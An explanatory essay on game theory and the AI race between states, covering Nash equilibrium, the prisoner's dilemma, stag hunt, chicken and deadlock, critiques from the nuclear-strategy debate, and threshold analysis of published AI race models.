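# When Nash equilibrium reasoning applies to catastrophic AI misuse by states

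## Games, strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing only its own. John Nash introduced the concept in 1950. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it, and students of war have applied it to arms races and nuclear deterrence. More recently, people have used it in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to support the claim that rival states, above all the United States and China, cannot avoid racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. On this view, a state that held back would only give its rival the advantage.

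Formal models support both sides of this debate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found that two states will both speed up if each expects the benefits of being first to outweigh the risks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found that each state does best by stopping if the states consider losing control of ASI bad enough. These results are compatible because each holds only for the game defined in its paper. Judging whether either game resembles the real world requires some terms from game theory.

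### The parts of a game

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game by its players, a finite list of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Here the players are two states, A and B. An action is something a player can do at a given moment. Most AI race models include only two actions, racing (developing fast with less safety) and pausing (holding back).

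"Pausing" and "racing" mean different things in different models. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state temporarily halts development, while a racing state continues with standard safety precautions at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues contrast a "baseline" pace with an "accelerated" one that gives risk mitigation a lower priority. A state that developed AI at an ordinary speed with ordinary precautions would therefore be racing in the first model and, arguably, pausing in the second.

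A strategy is a plan for what a player does in every situation it may face. If the two states choose without seeing each other's choice, a strategy is a single action. If B sees A's choice first, B has four strategies: always pause, always race, copy A, or do the opposite of A. Threats and promises are conditional strategies, like the last two.

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. For many purposes, only the order of the numbers matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents a game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, then again with 100, 99 and 1, and it is the same game because each player ranks the outcomes the same way. When chance is involved, the sizes of the numbers matter too. Suppose a state assigns 10 to winning a race and 0 to losing it, and is indifferent between a guaranteed draw and a coin toss between winning and losing. Its payoff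 for the draw is then 5. A more cautious state would prefer the guaranteed draw to the toss, so it would assign the draw more than 5. Payoffs therefore already include the player's attitude to risk. They can't be compared between players, so a 4 for A and a 4 for B do not mean that the two states are equally pleased.

### Finding the equilibria of a table

A table can fully describe a game with two players who each have two actions. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

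| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. If B pauses, A's best response is to pause (4 rather than 3). If B races, A's best response is to race (2 rather than 1). The same holds for B, because the table is symmetric. A Nash equilibrium is a cell in which both players are making a best response, and one can find the equilibria by checking in each cell whether either player could do better by switching strategy alone.

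- Both pause (4, 4). A state that switched to racing alone would drop from 4 to 3. Neither wants to switch, so this is an equilibrium.
- A pauses and B races (1, 3). A would rise from 1 to 2 by racing as well. This is not an equilibrium.
- A races and B pauses (3, 1). Now B would rise from 1 to 2 by racing. This is not an equilibrium either.
- Both race (2, 2). A state that paused alone would drop from 2 to 1. This is an equilibrium.

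Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe the same check as an announcement test. A set of strategies passes if no player would want to reconsider after all players announced their strategies at once. Mutual racing passes even though both states would be better off if both paused, because the test covers only changes that one player makes alone. To raise their payoffs from 2 to 4, the states would both have to pause.

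### Four games from four payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the standard labels for the payoffs in a symmetric table like this one. Here, R (reward) is what each state gets if both pause, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both race. If only one state races, it gets T (temptation), and the state that pauses gets S (sucker's payoff). Comparing R with T gives a state's best response if its rival pauses, and comparing S with P gives its best response if its rival races. Together, these best responses determine which cells are equilibria. The games below all use the numbers 1 to 4 as payoffs and differ only in which number goes with which label.

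In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now better for A if B pauses (4 rather than 3) and also if B races (2 rather than 1). A strategy that is best for a player whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. Racing is dominant for both states, so both race and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had paused. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better by staying silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work, so a state in this position need not guess what its rival is thinking.

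The stag hunt has the order R > T > P > S, as in the table worked through above. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma, because each side will do its part if it is confident that the other will. (Some definitions also allow P to equal or exceed T, which doesn't change the equilibria.) An AI race could have this structure if a rushed system might ruin the winner along with everyone else. A state would then prefer not to start a race, but it would race if its rival were already doing so, because falling behind would add to the danger it already faced.

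Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoff order is T > R > S > P, so mutual racing is now the worst outcome for each player.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each state wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither state randomises, and in each of them one state races while the other pauses. Each state prefers the equilibrium in which it races. Biologists call this the snowdrift game, and *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2011) uses that name.

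In the harmony game R exceeds T and S exceeds P, for instance R > T > S > P.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Racing adds so much danger here that no lead over the rival makes up for it. Pausing is therefore each state's dominant strategy, and mutual pausing is the only equilibrium. Neither state needs a treaty or trust in the other to pause. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) gives the example of a government of convinced free traders, which would keep its markets open whatever other countries did.

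Oye adds deadlock, a case that the other four can obscure. Its order is T > P > R > S, so both sides race and prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which leaves them nothing to negotiate about. The AI race model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this order in a single round, with payoffs of 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, so two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, though, unsafe development builds up a risk of an accident that makes a player lose everything. Two players who always choose safety can each expect a total of 59. Two who never choose it can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the accident. Once the accident risk passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent, the deadlock becomes a social dilemma, because both players would prefer mutual safety even though the unsafe action still has the higher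 payoff in every round.

Behaviour alone is not enough to identify which game two states are playing. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Two states that are both racing could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, or in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. Better assurances might end the race in the stag hunt but would do nothing in the other two. The subject matter is not enough to identify the game either. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI risk scenarios in the form of simple games, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These pairings are reasonable as examples, but Abraham and colleagues obtain both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt (which they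 call a coordination game) from a single model of a capability race, depending on how large the shared risk is.

### Nash's existence theorem

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks one action. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two computer networks and a defender can guard only one. The defender wants their choices to match and the attacker wants them to differ, as in the game of matching pennies, so whatever they choose, one of them would rather switch. Players can instead use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities, much as tax inspectors do when they audit at random. If both sides pick each network half the time, neither can improve its expected payoff by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

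Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise and care about their expected payoffs. A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure (non-random) strategies, and a "definite set of payments" for every combination of those strategies.

The proof takes less than a page. Nash matched each combination of strategies with the combinations made up of every player's best responses to it. He then used a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani to show that at least one combination must be among its own best responses, which makes it an equilibrium by definition. The 1951 paper contains an improved proof of the same result.

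Nash's theorem does not cover games with infinitely many strategies, and some of these have no equilibrium. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, for example, there is no equilibrium because a player who is not winning can always name a larger number. Many infinite games do have equilibria, but the theorem does not guarantee them. The theorem also does not establish whether an equilibrium is good for anyone, or whether there is only one. The stag hunt table has a third equilibrium, in which each state pauses with probability one half and expects a payoff of 2.5.

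Nash used the word "solution" more narrowly than "equilibrium". In his 1951 paper, a game is solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that each player can take its strategy from any of them and the combination is still an equilibrium. A finite game can therefore have several equilibria but no solution. In the stag hunt, for example, if A pauses, as in the good equilibrium, and B races, as in the bad one, the combination is not an equilibrium.

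Mixed strategies also make the exact size of a payoff matter. In the chicken table above, each state races half the time in the mixed equilibrium. If mutual racing is a catastrophe worth −100 instead of 1, the order of the four payoffs and the two lopsided equilibria stay the same. But in the mixed equilibrium, each state races with a probability of only 1 in 103.

### Prediction, advice and agreement

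An equilibrium is a mathematical property of a game, and relating it to what people or governments do requires interpretation. Holt and Roth distinguish several such interpretations, and arguments about AI races often shift from one to another.

If an adviser told every player what to do and the advice were not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it, assuming the others followed it. But a government usually wants advice for itself alone, without knowing whether its rival will follow the same plan. In the stag hunt, "pause" is sound advice for A if B also pauses, but if B races, A gets 1 when it could have had 2. A dominant strategy avoids this problem because it is best whatever the rival does. This is a large part of why it matters so much whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game a self-interested state does best to race whatever its rival does,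 while in a stag hunt or a game of chicken its best choice depends on what the rival does.

Using an equilibrium as a prediction requires a reason to think the players would arrive at it. They might be perfect reasoners who work it out, or they might adjust to each other over many rounds until nobody wants to change. Laboratory evidence is mixed. Holt and Roth report that behaviour quickly settles on the equilibrium in some games, while in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor. They also report that first-time players often miss it even in games where they later learn to play it. This is a problem for forecasting an AI race because, as they note, many military and political conflicts happen only once in their exact form, so the players have no record to learn from and must guess at each other's thinking. The prisoner's dilemma itself began as an experiment. In 1950 Merrill Flood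 and Melvin Dresher, working at RAND, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. Nash replied that a hundred rounds make a different game, and that the result did not show that defecting is irrational in a single round.

The last use of Nash equilibrium is to identify stable agreements, which each party wants to keep as long as the others do, even without a court or police force to enforce them. Mutual pausing is a stable agreement in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, and declaring a pause does not make it one. Holt and Roth discuss American appellate judges, who had been hiring law clerks earlier and earlier for fear of losing them to other judges. The judges agreed to a year-long moratorium that ended in September 2003. Because the moratorium did not change the judges' incentives, Holt and Roth predicted that it would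 need further changes to last.

The equilibria in the two AI models from the start of this section are interpreted differently. Roussel and colleagues state that their equilibria identify stable outcomes and do not predict what the other player will do. Abraham and colleagues predict that if the United States and China both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, both "will prioritize acceleration over risk mitigation". This forecast needs evidence about how governments behave as well as a correct payoff table.

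### What counts as catastrophic AI misuse by states

The phrase covers three sorts of conduct that have little in common besides the scale of the possible harm.

One form of misuse is reckless development, in which a state builds very powerful AI too quickly or with too few precautions, and the system escapes control or fails disastrously. Nobody intends the disaster, but it can still be called misuse because the state knowingly risks the lives of its own citizens and of people elsewhere.

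A state might also deliberately use AI in an attack, where harm to the victim is the purpose. It could use AI to cripple another country's infrastructure through its computer networks, to develop a biological weapon, or to carry out a disarming strike, meaning an attempt to destroy a rival's forces before they can retaliate.

The last is a standing threat of mutual ruin, in which a state arranges for an attack on it to bring down both sides. If the threat works, it is never carried out. The danger is that it might fail to deter an attack or be triggered by mistake.

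Most published models deal with reckless development. Roussel and colleagues allow a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe, which is always a loss of control that harms both developer and rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers a choice between safe and unsafe development. Even the *GT-HarmBench* scenario on lethal autonomous weapons does not include the option of using them. In it, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over drones that can kill without human confirmation, and the options are to build the drones or accept verifiable limits on them.

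Abraham and colleagues combine the use of AI to make biological or cyber weapons, instability between great powers, and uncontrolled AGI into a single shared cost of acceleration. Both states bear this cost in full when AGI arrives if at least one of them has accelerated, but neither state decides whether to attack. A model of that decision would need an action called "attack", a payoff for the attacker that may be very different from the victim's, and rules for who moves first and whether the victim can strike back. In such a game, racing might well be a state's dominant strategy even though attacking would be ruinous, so a proof that states will race is not evidence that they will use the AI they build to attack.

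## The argument that an ill-defined game has no solution

The AI race models discussed so far at least define a game, but many claims about game theory and AI only describe a scenario. Suppose a commentator writes that the United States and China both want superintelligence first, that either could cause a catastrophe on the way, and that racing is therefore the Nash equilibrium. The commentator has named two players, a prize and a danger, but hasn't specified what else the states could do, who moves first, what each can see of the other's work, or how either government weighs the prize against the danger.

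The objection to such claims has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A Nash equilibrium is a property of a fully specified game.
2. Scenarios of AI catastrophe between states leave essential elements of the game unspecified.
3. Different reasonable ways of filling the gaps produce games with different equilibria.
4. So there is no such thing as "the" Nash equilibrium of the scenario.

Premise 1 follows from the definition, since without a list of strategies and their payoffs nobody can check whether a player would gain by switching. Nash's existence theorem assumes both, so it can't supply them. Asking for the equilibrium of an ill-defined game is like asking for the real solutions of x² + bx + 1 = 0 without giving b. There are two if b is 3, one if b is 2 and none if b is 1.

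The equation also shows why premises 1 and 2 are not enough. Someone who knows only that b is greater than 2 can still conclude that the equation has two negative real solutions. Likewise, if every reasonable way of completing a scenario produced a game in which both states race in equilibrium, an analyst could conclude that they race without knowing which game is the real one. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, and its defender has to show that reasonable completions give different answers to the question at issue.

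There is plenty of room for disagreement about which game two states are playing. Suppose each state has two actions and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes. Each can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Merging the tables that differ only in how they label the players and actions leaves 78 distinct games, a count that Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, takes from Rapoport and Guyer. Many of these make no sense as descriptions of an AI race, so the number overstates the difficulty. But the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken, the harmony game and deadlock each fit some plausible account of what the two governments want, and they don't have the same equilibria.

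### Unknown numbers and missing entries

An analyst may have listed the players, actions and outcomes but still have an unknown parameter, such as the probability that a rushed system escapes control. The analyst can treat it as a variable, solve the game for each value and see how the solution changes.

John Harsanyi also developed a standard treatment for games whose players don't know such numbers about each other. Each player has a "type" representing its private information, and the others assign probabilities to its possible types. Myerson (1992) cites a result by Mertens and Zamir that the sets of types can in principle always be made large enough to represent all the relevant uncertainty players have about each other. Myerson adds that this makes the model far more complex. Such a situation is a well-defined game with incomplete information, so premise 2 does not apply to it.

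An analyst cannot use a letter to represent an action that nobody has listed. In the earlier stag hunt, mutual pausing gives each state 4, mutual racing gives each 2, a lone racer gets 3 and a lone pauser gets 1. Suppose each state could also sabotage the other's laboratories. If sabotaging a racing rival is worth 3 to the saboteur, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because either state could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to sabotage. If sabotaging a pausing rival is worth 5, mutual pausing is no longer an equilibrium either. Varying the four original payoffs would not reveal that sabotage was possible. Unlisted outcomes and unlisted players cause the same problem.

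Watching what governments do may not supply the missing payoffs. In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) argues that defining payoffs by choices is conceptually impossible in game theory, and that it is misleading to claim an experimental procedure could uncover the players' payoffs. There is also a practical obstacle. As noted earlier, two racing states could be in any of several games, and neither has left a record of what it would do if its rival paused.

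### What each kind of answer requires

How much an analyst must know depends on the claim. The table assumes that the list of players and actions is complete.

| Claim | What else the analyst must know | In an AI race between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A has a dominant strategy | A's own ranking of the outcomes | Whether A prefers racing alone to mutual pausing, and mutual racing to pausing alone |
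| A pair of actions is a pure equilibrium (nobody randomises) | Both players' rankings | The same two comparisons, for A and for B |
| The players randomise in equilibrium | Cardinal payoffs, meaning payoffs whose sizes matter as well as their order | How much worse mutual racing is than falling behind |
| A pair of strategies is a Bayesian equilibrium (each player does its best given its uncertainty about the other) | The possible types of each player, their probabilities, and cardinal payoffs for each type | How likely B is to be a cautious state, and what a cautious B and a reckless B would each value |
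| A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (every threat would be worth carrying out) | The order of moves, what each player has observed when it moves, and the rankings (or cardinal payoffs, if chance plays a part) | Whether B would see A racing in time to respond, and whether B would then want to |

A dominance claim requires far less information than the others, since it takes only two comparisons for one state. Introductions to the subject tend to begin with the table already filled in, which makes it hard to see how much information the other claims require. *Philosophy of Game Theory*, for instance, considers only two players, finite strategy sets and "precisely known payoff functions" for simplicity.

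### A game that rankings settle

The objection that nobody can put a number on a catastrophe is therefore too hasty. Zagare gives an example with two nuclear states, each of which can wait or attack. Each state ranks the outcomes from best (4) to worst (1). It most prefers to attack while the other waits (4), followed by the status quo, in which both wait (3), a war in which both attack (2), and being attacked while it waits (1).

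| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with attacking in place of racing, so war is the only equilibrium. Replacing the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 with 10, 9, −1,000,000 and −1,000,001 doesn't change that, even though war is now ruinous for both states and attacking gains each only one point, whatever the other does. Zagare shows that if A moves first and B replies after seeing A's move, the only equilibrium still ends in war.

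So an analyst who is sure of the rankings can solve this game without measuring anything. But the rankings are strong assumptions, because they require each state to prefer destroying a peaceful rival to living alongside it. Zagare notes that during the Eisenhower years some Americans pushed for a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union, while Eisenhower saw things differently. If they disagreed about which of the top two outcomes was better, they disagreed about which game the United States was in. If both states preferred the status quo to a successful attack and otherwise ranked the outcomes as before, they would be in a stag hunt, where mutual waiting is an equilibrium.

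In an AI race, the outcomes in the cells are often gambles. A state that races alone may gain a decisive lead or may lose control of its system. Before it can rank that gamble against mutual pausing, it has to consider the odds and how much worse the catastrophe would be than a lost lead, so even the dominance claim in the first row of the table depends on cardinal payoffs and probabilities. A state can rank the outcomes without them only when each cell holds a definite outcome, or when one gamble is better than another on any reasonable view.

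### The dispute over nuclear strategy

Critics of nuclear strategy often made this argument in the 1960s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published the founding book of game theory in 1944, and by the late 1950s a group of academics, many of them connected with RAND, were using its language to discuss deterrence. Morgenstern made the strongest claim, writing that the theory had already produced rules that applied directly to military problems. Schelling (1960) was more careful in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The theory assumes that players calculate their advantage from a consistent set of values, and Schelling warned that its results might be "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature", which would have to be judged later.

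The political scientist Philip Green attacked the use of game theory to analyze nuclear deterrence in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (January 1964), a forerunner of his book *Deadly Logic* (1966). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that one could in theory give numerical weights to values, but Green saw no reason to think that anyone could do so in practice for something like national survival. Green added that even known payoffs would not settle the matter, because a conflict that is not zero-sum, where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, usually has several reasonable outcomes over which the players must bargain. To predict the bargain, an analyst would need a complete psychological and economic profile of the opponents.

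Green's third objection was that the theory is static while real conflicts keep changing. At any given moment one may not know "what the game is, or who the players". This is harder to deal with than knowing the game and its players but not some of the numbers.

Green also had a version of premise 3, but aimed it at systems analysis, which compares military policies by calculating costs and damage. Herman Kahn of RAND had given estimates in different places of anywhere from 2 million to 90 million deaths from a "likely" nuclear attack. Green wrote that one can prove anything with figures this unconstrained. The game theorists were open to a related charge of circularity. If an analyst assumes that a nation has only the values deterrence serves, deterrence will come out as rational, but the analyst has only described a policy chosen beforehand.

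Anatol Rapoport was himself a leading game theorist, which made his critique in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) harder to dismiss. Its main technical complaint, as D. W. Harding reported in The New York Review of Books in 1970, was that the strategists had wrongly treated the conflict between the superpowers as a zero-sum game. In *Two-Person Game Theory*, Rapoport wrote that game theory had "insuperable limitations" as a guide to rational decisions in conflict, but that it could still give people insight into conflict, much as psychology gives them insight into themselves.

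The zero-sum complaint does not fit Schelling, who had treated pure conflict as a special case and said that most interesting international conflicts were not of that kind. Green, also a critic of the strategists, wrote that everyone in the field agreed that war was not zero-sum. The other critic's complaint, that the strategists picked the wrong game, implies that a better one was available. Green instead doubted that a conflict between great powers stays the same long enough to be any particular game, and only this doubt supports the conclusion that the scenario has no equilibrium.

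The defenders mostly made concessions on premise 2 but stood by the mathematics. In an exchange in the magazine's letters column in July 1970, the mathematician Morton Davis wrote that game theory never prescribes competitiveness. The players' attitudes are inputs to the theory, he wrote, and whoever applies it must first "decide if the shoe fits". Harding replied that players may revise what they value as they learn from a conflict, as couples do in a stable marriage, and that game theory neglects such cases. Davis's answer clears the theory of blame, but it also means that anyone who says a table fits a pair of states must show that it does, as the critics wanted.

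Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist and one of Green's targets, defended the profession differently. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), he maintained that the serious studies had made "little or no use of game theory" and had relied on detailed work on aircraft, bases, warning times and costs. He also conceded that no individual, much less a nation, has a complete ranking of all possible alternatives, and that nobody can in general define what "all possible alternatives" are. This gives critics nearly all they need for premise 2. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968) dismissed some attacks on the strategists as too scurrilous to answer but accepted that others raised important issues. In a 1980 preface, Schelling called the earlier hope of turning game theory towards applications in politics, law and other fields mistaken.

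The dispute continues. The economist Alexander Field argued that game theory offers little guidance about conflict, and Zagare replied that nobody concludes engineering is useless when a badly designed bridge falls down. Zagare is right, but his reply doesn't contradict the argument's premises, which concern what a user must supply before the method works, just as engineers must measure loads before they calculate.

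The exchange also shows how hard it is to identify a game after the fact. Some seventy years later, scholars still disagreed about which game von Neumann believed the superpowers were playing. Field held that von Neumann saw a prisoner's dilemma and therefore wanted the United States to strike first. William Poundstone, whose book Field relied on, had thought it more plausible that von Neumann saw a zero-sum game. Zagare pointed out that the advice to strike first doesn't follow from a prisoner's dilemma, where moving first brings no advantage, so von Neumann may have had another game in mind.

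### Models as fables

Another reply is that critics mistake what models are for. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, described game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, rather than an attempt to predict behaviour. In an interview with Sophie Roell, *The best books on Game Theory*, Ariel Rubinstein said that "a model is a fable". A fable leaves out nearly everything to isolate one thing. On this view, the prisoner's dilemma shows how two states could each act sensibly and both end up worse off, without describing Washington and Beijing.

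Schelling tells a story that supports this view. John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defence minister, told Schelling how much *The Strategy of Conflict* had helped him with a book he was writing on disarmament. Strachey had learned from it that conflict and common interest could be inseparable parts of one situation, a simpler idea than the ones Schelling had guessed. This improved his understanding without requiring him to specify any payoffs.

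The fable view, however, gives no reason to reject any premise of the four-step argument. Rubinstein accepts the conclusion more completely than most critics do. In the interview with Roell, he said he had never seen a game theorist give advice, based on the theory, that was more useful than a layman's, and he called it an illusion that something so simple could be applied to nuclear deterrence. In a popular 2013 article, quoted by the blogger Jayarava (2013), he wrote that comparing the euro crisis to a prisoner's dilemma or to chicken was no more profound than comparing it to a Greek tragedy.

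The reply limits which claims the argument threatens. A single well-defined game is enough to prove that states can end up racing even though both would prefer a pause, because this is only a claim about what is possible. But "The United States and China will race, because that is the Nash equilibrium" is a claim about two actual states, which no illustrative game can support. An advocate of racing can cite the prisoner's dilemma and an advocate of a treaty can cite the stag hunt, but neither game shows which one applies. Rubinstein (2004), in *Dilemmas of An Economic Theorist*, asks whether one should abandon a model that produces absurd conclusions or treat it as a limited set of assumptions that is bound to fail in some contexts. Anyone who chooses the second course still has to specify those contexts.

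The 1991 paper also challenges premise 2 more directly. Rubinstein argued there that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them and need not match the physical rules of the world. If two governments see no options besides racing and pausing, their game is not incomplete for leaving out an option that neither has thought of. This argument could be used to defend some predictions about what governments choose, but that would require evidence of how both governments see the situation, and they may see it differently. It can't be used to defend claims about what happens next, because whether a system escapes control depends on the system, even if every official involved believes it is safe.

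Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer hold that the story accompanying the table supplies the missing information. They describe a game model as a formal structure and an informal narrative, which helps the modeller build the structure and choose a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium or subgame-perfect equilibrium. A detailed enough story can therefore make premise 2 false for a particular scenario. If two governments must each decide by Friday whether to approve a training run, and neither will learn the other's decision until afterwards, the story has fixed the actions, the order of moves and the information, and only the payoffs remain to be found. The usual account of an AI race gives much less detail.

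### Finding the threshold

The most useful reply is to accept that a number is unknown and ask how large it would have to be to change the answer. Here the payoffs stay fixed at 4 for mutual pausing and 2 for mutual racing, while the payoffs for racing alone, t, and pausing alone, s, can vary (these are the earlier T and S). The thresholds t = 4 and s = 2 divide the possible values into four games, shown here with their pure equilibria.

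| | s below 2 | s between 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **t below 4** | Stag hunt: both pause, or both race | Harmony game: both pause |
| **t above 4** | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Chicken: one races and the other pauses |

An analyst can use this table without knowing the exact value of t. Suppose experts' estimates of t run from 2.5 to 3.8. All of them are below 4, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium whichever expert is right and whatever the value of s. Premise 3 is false for that question, because every reasonable completion gives the same answer. Whether mutual racing is also an equilibrium remains open, since that depends on s. If the estimates of t instead ran from 3 to 5, the analyst could say only that mutual pausing is an equilibrium if t is below 4. Premise 3 would then hold, but researchers would know to study whether t is below 4.

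Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. state their main results in this conditional form, where the condition is about how the states weigh the danger. The critics' argument applies only when someone asserts the results without that condition.

Wohlstetter described a related technique for comparing weapons systems. The analyst resolves every doubt in favour of the system that looks worse. If that system still loses, the doubts don't affect the result. In the example above, someone arguing that a mutual pause would be stable should use the estimate most favourable to racing, 3.8, and show that the pause would still be stable.

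Wohlstetter thought such arguments worked best where a few measurable quantities decided the result. One could predict fairly easily what 50 or 100 nuclear missiles of known accuracy would do to ten or so French air bases that had no warning and no shelter. Large land wars were much harder to predict because they depend on terrain, training and morale. An AI race also has measurable quantities, such as computing power, but the chance of losing control of a future system is not known the way a missile's accuracy is.

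Wohlstetter also saw that a formula full of letters could be mistaken for knowledge. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races had acquired enough adjustable terms to fit almost any pattern of military spending, so in practice they had become a way of classifying arms races. Wohlstetter wrote that it is easy to feel that "one is filling holes when one is only outlining them". The table of t and s could mislead in the same way. It has a place for almost any pair of states, but it doesn't show which place the United States and China occupy until someone estimates the payoffs.

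A threshold is also only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Wohlstetter's example was the common assumption that a country's military strength falls steadily with distance from home, which one could use to calculate where two powers are equally strong. But analysts who studied the ports, roads and railways found that the United States, 8,500 miles away, could deliver four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos as China could from 450 miles. Local bottlenecks mattered far more than long-distance transport, and no adjustment to the assumed rate of decline would have revealed them. The threshold at t = 4 has the same weakness because it assumes that the only alternative to pausing is racing. If a state can also get 5 by sabotaging a pausing rival, mutual pausing is not an equilibrium even when t is 2.5.

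## How the assumed cost of catastrophe changes the game

Three recent models of an AI race each calculate a threshold of this kind. In each, two states choose once, simultaneously, whether to race or pause. When the states are evenly matched, a low cost of catastrophe produces a prisoner's dilemma in all three models, and a higher cost produces a stag hunt. The threshold between the two games differs across the models, and only one model has a second threshold, beyond which pausing becomes dominant.

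### A cost that both states share

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two states will develop AGI, whatever they choose. The first state to do so receives a payoff A, and the other, which adopts the technology later, receives B. (Since A and B are payoffs here, the states are State 1 and State 2.) If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state still has a probability x of being first, where x is below one half. Both states pay the shared cost c if either of them accelerates. State 1's expected payoffs are:

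| | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **State 1 races** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If State 2 pauses, racing raises State 1's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to State 1's expected payoff, but racing also subtracts c. State 1's best response is therefore to race if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and to pause if it is less.

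If State 2 races, racing raises State 1's chance from x to 0.5, which is worth the same amount as before. But State 2's racing has already imposed c on both states, so State 1 loses nothing more by racing too. So racing is always the best response to a racing rival.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The dividing line is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A cost of 1 falls below it:

| c = 1 | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
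|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **State 1 races** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with racing dominant for both states. A cost of 3 is above the line:

| c = 3 | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **State 1 races** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

A state whose rival pauses now gets 6 by pausing and only 4.6 by racing, which makes this a stag hunt.

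When Abraham and colleagues weigh the benefits of being first against the risks, the benefit depends on how much racing improves the odds of winning the gap between A and B, not just on the size of the gap. This is why racing is not dominant in the second table, even though the gap is 8 and the cost is only 3. Since x lies between 0 and 0.5, the line is at most half the gap, so any cost above 4 would produce a stag hunt in this example.

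The odds matter as much as the cost. If a cautious state would still win 45 per cent of the time, the line falls to 0.4 and a cost of 1 is enough for a stag hunt. If it would win only 10 per cent of the time, the line rises to 3.2 and even a cost of 3 leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma. (In a repeated version of the model, the states' earnings before AGI arrives matter too.)

One can also read c as the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. If accelerating brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster, c = 1.6 corresponds to a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 16, twice the difference between winning and losing.

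### The probability of doom

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, separates the probability of disaster from its size. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot hold back an AI race unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a state can deter others by building nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A state that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with.

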